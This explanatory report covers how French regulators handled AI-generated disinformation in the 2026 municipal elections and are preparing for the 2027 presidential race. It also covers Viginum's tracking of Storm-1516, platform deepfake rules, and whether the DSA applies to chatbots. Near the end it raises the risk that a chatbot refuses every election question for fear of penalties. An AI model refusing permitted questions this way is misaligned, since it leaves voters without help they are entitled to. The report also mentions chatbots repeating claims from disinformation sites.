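- linked sites and accounts that disparaged candidates in Toulouse and Marseille, partly with AI-generated material.

AI was also used in local disputes with no reported foreign link. In the rural department of Creuse, AI-generated images targeted several candidates. One suggested that the outgoing mayor of Guéret had enriched herself, and she filed a complaint for defamation.

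This evidence is better than what officials offered for 2024 because the network considered visibility as well as activity. It makes a large national effect unlikely. It is less reassuring about individual towns, where a few hundred votes can decide the result and a smear could reach enough people without registering nationally. Arcom's report gives no audience figures that would show whether this happened.

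Arcom recorded no major incident on either weekend, and the authorities never needed the separate channel they had set up for domestic disinformation. However, someone claiming to work for Arcom asked Meta for access to the reporting form reserved for authorities, and Meta contacted Arcom about it. Because an official channel speeds up reports, it is attractive to people who want an opponent's posts taken down.

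### Preparing for the 2027 presidential election

Arcom expects a higher risk in 2027 and plans a "stress test" beforehand with everyone involved in organising and protecting the vote. In such exercises, participants typically work through invented incidents to find out who would act and how fast. The test could expose problems that a quiet municipal campaign did not, such as a company that answers its generic contact address only on weekdays.

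The legal position will be stronger than in March 2026 because the Commission's guidelines apply to national elections without a prior finding of risk, the rapid response system should start automatically, and candidates can apply for the special court order. Other rules may come too late. In July 2026 Parliament was still debating the bill that would put Arcom in charge of most of the new EU regulation on political advertising, alongside the CNIL. The EU's stricter duties for AI systems intended to influence how people vote are due to apply only from 2 December 2027, months after the election.

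Fact-checkers told Arcom in April 2026 that they did not know whether platforms and the EU would keep funding them. Before the municipal elections, they, other civil-society groups and researchers had reported that their relations with the large platforms were getting worse.

### Political balance rules for video creators

On 19 November 2026 Arcom announced that some large video creators would have to give presidential candidates fair exposure, as television and radio do. 24matins' *Présidentielle 2027, les créateurs de contenus soumis au pluralisme* (2026) names HugoDécrypte and Guillaume Pley, two popular interviewers, as the kind of creator Arcom has in mind. The rules cover only video channels that regularly discuss the election and influence public debate, according to Loupia's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026).

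This is a different task from fighting manipulation. A creator who interviews one candidate ten times and ignores the rest can give that candidate an unfair advantage while being honest and having no fake followers. A network of fake accounts can distort a campaign even when every major creator treats the candidates equally. The rules would do little against an operation like the online one in favour of a far-right candidate that preceded the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election, unless it worked through the few large channels they cover. Euronews' *Présidentielle* (2026) nevertheless presents the decision as a way to reduce foreign interference and avoid a repeat of that election.

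The legal argument is that some YouTube channels count as on-demand audiovisual services, which the 1962 law on presidential elections already covers. IREDIC's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026), from a French media-law institute, sets out two phases:

- From 16 March to 4 April 2027, treatment must be fair. A creator can give more time to candidates with more support or a more active campaign.
- From 5 to 30 April, candidates and their supporters must have equal speaking time and airtime.

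Airtime is the harder of the two to count. In presidential elections it includes the candidate's own words and any segments about the candidate that are not explicitly unfavourable. Maistre had told deputies that this system was so refined that it had become somewhat counterproductive. He was referring to its use by broadcasters, which have staff to do the counting.

Maistre had also said in 2025 that he did not see how France could impose its balance rules on social networks. The new decision does not quite contradict him, because he was talking about the platforms, which host millions of accounts, while Arcom now wants to treat a small number of channels as media services in their own right.

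Some creators objected at once. The headline of RTL's *Nous ne nous laisserons pas faire* (2026) quotes one reaction, which translates roughly as "we won't let them do this to us". *Présidentielle 2027* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) reports sharp criticism from digital creators and others in the sector. It identifies the underlying issues as editorial freedom and whether Arcom can regulate platforms dominated by algorithms.

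Arcom has responded to concerns about editorial freedom by promising to apply the rules lightly. Svoboda (2026) reported in *Arcom / Présidentielle* that its president, Martin Ajdari, called creators' news coverage "new and massive" and promised "pragmatism and humility". Creators will not have to regularly report speaking time. Arcom intends to talk to them first and to act only on obvious, repeated breaches that could affect democratic debate. Inviting one candidate without immediately inviting the rivals should not be a breach, but regularly favouring one candidate could be. This makes the rules much less intrusive than those for television, but it leaves creators unsure what counts as a breach, and a cautious one might decide not to interview any candidates.

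The objection about algorithms is harder to answer. A television channel can't meet its obligations by showing one candidate at 8 p.m. and another at 3 a.m., and Arcom has issued formal notices over this. YouTube has no broadcast schedule. A creator could publish an hour-long interview with each candidate, and the recommendation system could bring one interview five million views and another fifty thousand. The creator would have complied, but the candidates' exposure would be very unequal.

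Timing is also a problem. The equal-time phase lasts 26 days, and Arcom, which had about 380 staff in early 2025, will not receive routine figures from creators. It will have to rely on complaints and its own monitoring, and then show that a breach was repeated. Arcom can impose sanctions, but the election might well be over by then.

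## Foreign interference and AI-generated media

Arcom relies on Viginum for evidence of foreign operations online. This service belongs to the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and looks for foreign actors who enter French debate under false identities. Domestic manipulation is outside its remit, so it would not investigate French activists who made a deepfake of a local rival. Viginum can't punish platforms, but Arcom passes its findings to the European Commission, which can use them to do so.

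### How a finding reaches the Commission

Suppose that 25,000 fake accounts start promoting the same story on a very large platform. Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, gave a network of this size as an example of a systemic risk when he and the SGDSN's head, Nicolas Roche, appeared before deputies in April 2026. Their account in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 58* (2026), together with Arcom's March 2026 assessment, suggests the following sequence:

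1. Viginum spots the accounts in publicly available data. It is not an intelligence service and uses only open sources, under the supervision of the data protection authority, the CNIL.
2. Its analysts follow technical links from one account or website to the next until they find who first published the material. Linking the network to a known operation can take six hours. A new operation can take two and a half months.
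3. Viginum gives Arcom the technical evidence.
4. Arcom, as digital services coordinator, sends it to the Commission.
5. The Commission can use it in the formal proceedings it has opened against several large platforms.

The 25,000 fake accounts show only that someone attacked the service. If they stayed active for weeks after Viginum reported them, that would suggest the company's countermeasures were inadequate. Arcom does not say which findings it has passed on or what the Commission did with them, so it is hard to tell how much those findings have contributed.

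Arcom and Viginum had worked together under the 2018 law since Viginum's creation in 2021. On 4 July 2024, between the two rounds of the snap legislative elections, their heads signed an agreement on how to share information and expertise on platform regulation and foreign interference (Arcom, 2024). Arcom's press release, *Mise en œuvre du règlement européen sur les services numériques* (2024), links the agreement to Arcom's new role under the DSA and to the approaching Paris Olympics.

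A decree of 11 February 2026 then tasked Viginum with detecting and documenting operations that contribute to systemic risks under the DSA. Viginum's new legal framework also lets it collect data from small social networks. Previously it could collect data only from networks with more than five million monthly visitors, although some operations start on much smaller ones. However, the Commission can make little use of findings from small networks until the operation spreads to a very large platform.

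This process is too slow to stop an operation during a campaign. Viginum therefore also reports fake accounts directly to platforms, and fake websites to AFNIC, which manages the .fr domain. The platforms and AFNIC decide whether to close them. Roche said that platforms cooperated better than usual during the 2026 municipal campaign, probably in part because the government had announced that it would publish weekly bulletins.

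Outside election periods, Viginum prefers to let operations continue so that it can trace them further back. But during the municipal campaign, it warned candidates early and went public quickly, at the risk of cutting its investigations short.

### Viginum's tests for a manipulation operation

Governments, researchers and journalists often describe the same operation in different ways, so Viginum proposed a common concept, the "information manipulation set". This is a collection of behaviours, tools and manipulation techniques that analysts believe belong to the same malicious actor or group, even if they don't know who that is.

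To meet the concealment test, operators must clearly be trying to stop others from linking their accounts and websites to one another or to them. The coordination test requires that the accounts and sites work together and appear to serve the same sponsor. A government that openly attacks France on its official account fails the concealment test. A lone prankster with one anonymous account meets that test but fails the coordination test.

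Neither of Viginum's two tests depends on whether the content is true. This matters because Brillant estimated that 80% of what foreign operations spread is true material used manipulatively, and that only 20% of operations create something false. Roche, however, listed four criteria for foreign digital interference, including that the information be manifestly inaccurate or misleading. The two positions are compatible if true material taken out of context counts as misleading. But a network that promotes an accurate story without distorting it could meet both tests and still fall outside Roche's definition.

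The concealment test also excludes some of the most influential foreign voices. Asked about American interference, Roche replied that Donald Trump's MAGA movement mostly spreads open propaganda, because an account with 60 million followers has no need to hide. Such an account could reach far more French voters than a covert network. Excluding it is reasonable, because a state service that investigated openly expressed opinions would come close to policing them. But it means Viginum's findings cover only part of foreign influence on a French election.

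### Arcom's case against deepfakes, and Storm-1516

Arcom gives three reasons why deepfakes are particularly dangerous during an election:

- They can push people to vote for or against a candidate, or not to vote at all.
- They can spread so fast and so widely that fact-checkers respond too late.
- They can make people doubt everything they see, which makes it harder for voters to reach an informed decision.

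One example is Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that targeted Germany's federal election of February 2025. The operators used AI to create more than a hundred websites, which spread many deepfakes of politicians, including Annalena Baerbock, Robert Habeck and Marcus Faber. The websites were meant to look like news sites, because a fabricated video looks more credible when a news site reports it.

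This example fits Viginum's concept well, since the operators hid behind invented sites and used them together. It also shows how AI reduces the effort needed at each stage, from making the video to writing the articles around it. But Arcom does not report how many Germans saw the deepfakes, how quickly fact-checkers responded or whether anyone voted differently. The example is good evidence that foreign operators use deepfakes in elections, but not that any of Arcom's three dangers occurred in Germany.

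Storm-1516 has also targeted France. In a May 2025 report, Viginum attributed 77 operations to it, and by April 2026 the total had passed 160. During the municipal campaign, it used fake local news sites built by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia, and his network, CopyCop. Brillant said the network had created nearly 120 such sites in France since the previous summer. Most of the content was harmless AI-generated local news, with occasional criticism of the government slipped in. He said the sites were not very well made but could still fool people.

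### What the evidence says about the danger

The institutions have different concerns. Arcom's three reasons are general arguments about deepfakes. Roche was much less concerned about deepfakes, and told deputies that if they were the only problem, "we would be in the best of worlds". He was more worried that AI would make many more operations possible, and that manipulators would contaminate AI models' answers.

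Viginum has regularly documented two malicious uses of AI since mid-2024. Operators use it to make convincing false content, often humorous rather than a deepfake, because people share what makes them smile. They also use it to run fake accounts, since AI can vary the timing of posts so that an account looks human, while ordinary bots post in regular patterns that are easy to spot. Brillant expects operators to also use AI to flood several platforms with the same message in several languages within a very short time, which Viginum had not yet seen.

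The platforms raise some of the same concerns in their own DSA risk reports. Meta says that generative AI gives malicious actors new ways to target people, and that it has seen more attempts to deceive users with fraud, disinformation or deepfakes. Google says AI has made existing frauds more convincing without creating new kinds. Snapchat reports few deepfakes on its service.

The researchers Michał Klincewicz, Mark Alfano and Amir Fard coined the term "slopaganda" for cheap AI-generated content that propagandists spread in large quantities. Individual items may convince nobody, but together they can drown out better information. In France, the deputies David and Saint-Paul (2025) discussed the growing use of AI in foreign interference in *L’irruption de l’intelligence artificielle dans les ingérences étrangères*. David told the April hearing that the two had proposed an EU-wide ban on fake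 accounts.

Viginum detected about 300 foreign operations of all kinds in 2024. Such attempts are common, but the count has grown over the years partly because detection has improved. Viginum has developed a "Vigiscore" to compare how visible and viral operations are.

The number of views a manipulation campaign gets does not show how much effect it had. Brillant defines an effect as a change in behaviour, and said that no serious study had yet found a reliable way to measure it for such a campaign. A video with a million views may change nobody's mind. He said that fake accounts linked to Azerbaijan got only a few dozen views during the 2024 unrest in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, but probably hardened the positions of some independence leaders. He gave no measurement to support this.

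Sylvie Josserand, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement National, argued at the Assemblée nationale hearing that officials exaggerate the problem. She quoted an estimate that false information makes up only 0.16% of the time people in France spend on media, or about 23 seconds in every four hours. She attributed the estimate to a Viginum report of September 2025, which Brillant said he could not recall.

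Her figure helps correct the idea that voters see a great many falsehoods. But an average is a poor guide to the last days of a close race or to a small group that sees far more than others. It also leaves out true material promoted deceptively, which Brillant estimates is most of what foreign operators use.

Arcom's argument about speed seems the strongest of its three reasons. A candidate can deny a fake video within minutes, but the denial has to reach the people who saw the video. The argument about distrust is plausible, and Brillant and Roche both see the destruction of trust as a central aim of foreign operations. Distrust can also help dishonest politicians dismiss a genuine recording as AI. This is difficult for the authorities too, because every public warning about a deepfake that few people had seen may add to the distrust. The claim that deepfakes change votes is the least well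 supported.

### What each platform forbids

Arcom's assessment summarises the platforms' rules on synthetic media. It leaves out most exceptions, such as those for parody.

| Service | Main rule on synthetic or manipulated media |
|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Meta may label realistic content that is especially likely to deceive people on a matter of public interest, and can reject it in an ad |
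| X | Covers deceptive media that could cause widespread confusion on public issues, threaten public safety or do serious harm, including genuine images shown out of context |
| YouTube | Covers misleading manipulated content that could do serious harm, and old footage presented as a current event |
| TikTok | Requires disclosure of content that AI has wholly or substantially made or altered; bans edits that could mislead people about real events |
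| LinkedIn | Bans deceptive synthetic media that does not clearly disclose that it is fake or altered |
| Bing | Microsoft bans creating and spreading deceptive AI content on all its services |
| Snapchat | Bans making deepfakes; in ads, bans fraudulent or deceptive likenesses of real people |
| Google Search | Bans media that deceives by showing events that clearly never happened |
| Wikipedia | No specific rule, but its community bans misleading content and can quickly delete articles suspected of being AI-generated |

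The rules differ mainly in whether they depend on how content was made or on whether it deceives. TikTok's disclosure duty applies to harmless AI-generated videos as well as malicious ones. This makes the rule simpler to apply, since moderators don't have to decide what is misleading, but it treats a campaign's AI-generated illustration the same way as a forged confession. Meta's rule concentrates on serious deception, which leaves more to Meta's judgement, and the wording "may label" commits the company to very little.

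Rules about AI don't apply to genuine footage that someone presents as showing something else, such as a video of a riot in another country posted as if it showed Paris on polling day. The X and YouTube rules explicitly cover this kind of deception.

### Why labels fail when they depend on the uploader

The person who uploads a post often decides whether to label it as AI-generated, even where the platform requires labels. Arcom therefore warns users that labels may be missing or unreliable. Operators like Storm-1516 won't label their own fakes, and voters who get used to seeing labels may mistake an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

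If a user reports unlabelled AI content, the platform adds the label itself. That helps later viewers, but people who saw the content before the report may never learn that it was fake. The platform also has to judge correctly whether the content came from AI.

TikTok, Meta, Google and Microsoft support C2PA, a technical alternative to trusting the uploader's word. It attaches secure metadata to a file, recording where the content came from and any changes to it. This works only if the tool that made the file adds the metadata and nobody removes it. A video without this record isn't necessarily fake, because many genuine recordings have none. Viginum has also published the code of two tools for detecting AI-generated content, and the non-profit AI Forensics offers users a guide, which can only help them estimate how likely it is that AI made something.

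### What the AI Act requires

Arcom's assessment describes the platforms' labelling tools as an obligation under article 50 of the EU's AI Act. This is imprecise, because the article mainly regulates those who make or use AI systems, not platforms that merely host the results. It has three rules that matter for synthetic media:

- Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a machine-readable way so that software can recognise it as artificial.
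- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For evidently satirical or artistic works, a discreet notice is enough.
- Anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. A platform that offers its own image generator has to comply as the provider of that generator. A consultant who fakes a rival candidate's speech has to disclose that it is fake, but the Act's definition of a user excludes purely personal, non-professional activity. A person who reposts the consultant's video has not used AI to make it, so this duty doesn't apply to them either.

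The machine-readable mark is the most promising of the three because it doesn't depend on the honesty of the person posting. But foreign operators can look for a generator that doesn't add a mark, or try to remove the mark afterward.

Arcom mentions article 50 only in a footnote and describes no role for itself in enforcing it. Arcom's influence over labels comes from the DSA's rules on systemic risk.

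### Whether the DSA covers built-in chatbots

A chatbot built into a platform raises a different legal problem because it writes new text instead of showing a post that someone else wrote. Arcom wants the Commission to issue guidelines that would settle how far the DSA and its liability rules apply to such chatbots.

A company must assess and reduce the risks its chatbot creates for elections if the chatbot counts as part of a very large platform or search engine, but it could argue that these duties don't apply if the chatbot is a separate service. Microsoft includes Bing's generative AI features in its risk report for the search engine, which suggests that it regards them as part of the service, at least for this purpose, though another company might treat its chatbot as separate.

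The DSA's liability exemption for hosted content fits a user's post much better than an answer written by the company's own system. A chatbot's provider could therefore be subject to the duties on systemic risk without benefiting from that exemption.

Chatbots can mislead voters even without deepfakes. In tests that the non-profit Democracy Reporting International ran in March 2024, chatbots often invented information about elections and sometimes gave the wrong voting date (Leautier, 2024, in *Elections*, a dossier from the CNIL's digital innovation laboratory). Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are a poor guide to current error rates.

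Manipulated sources are likely to remain a problem for longer. Leautier also cites a finding by NewsGuard, which rates news sites, that some chatbots repeated claims from Russian disinformation sites. Fake local newspapers like Dougan's could mislead people in the same way. Even if few people visit such a site, a chatbot that searches the web might use it to answer questions from many more. Viginum's measure of visibility could miss this if it counts only views and shares on platforms.

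Stricter duties could also make chatbots less useful. Microsoft rates the risk of Bing restricting information too much as higher for its generative AI features than for the service as a whole. A company worried about penalties could make its chatbot refuse every question about an election. Leautier describes two alternatives: the chatbot can send users to an official website or answer from retrieved documents. Answering from documents gives voters more help, but the chatbot can still make mistakes.
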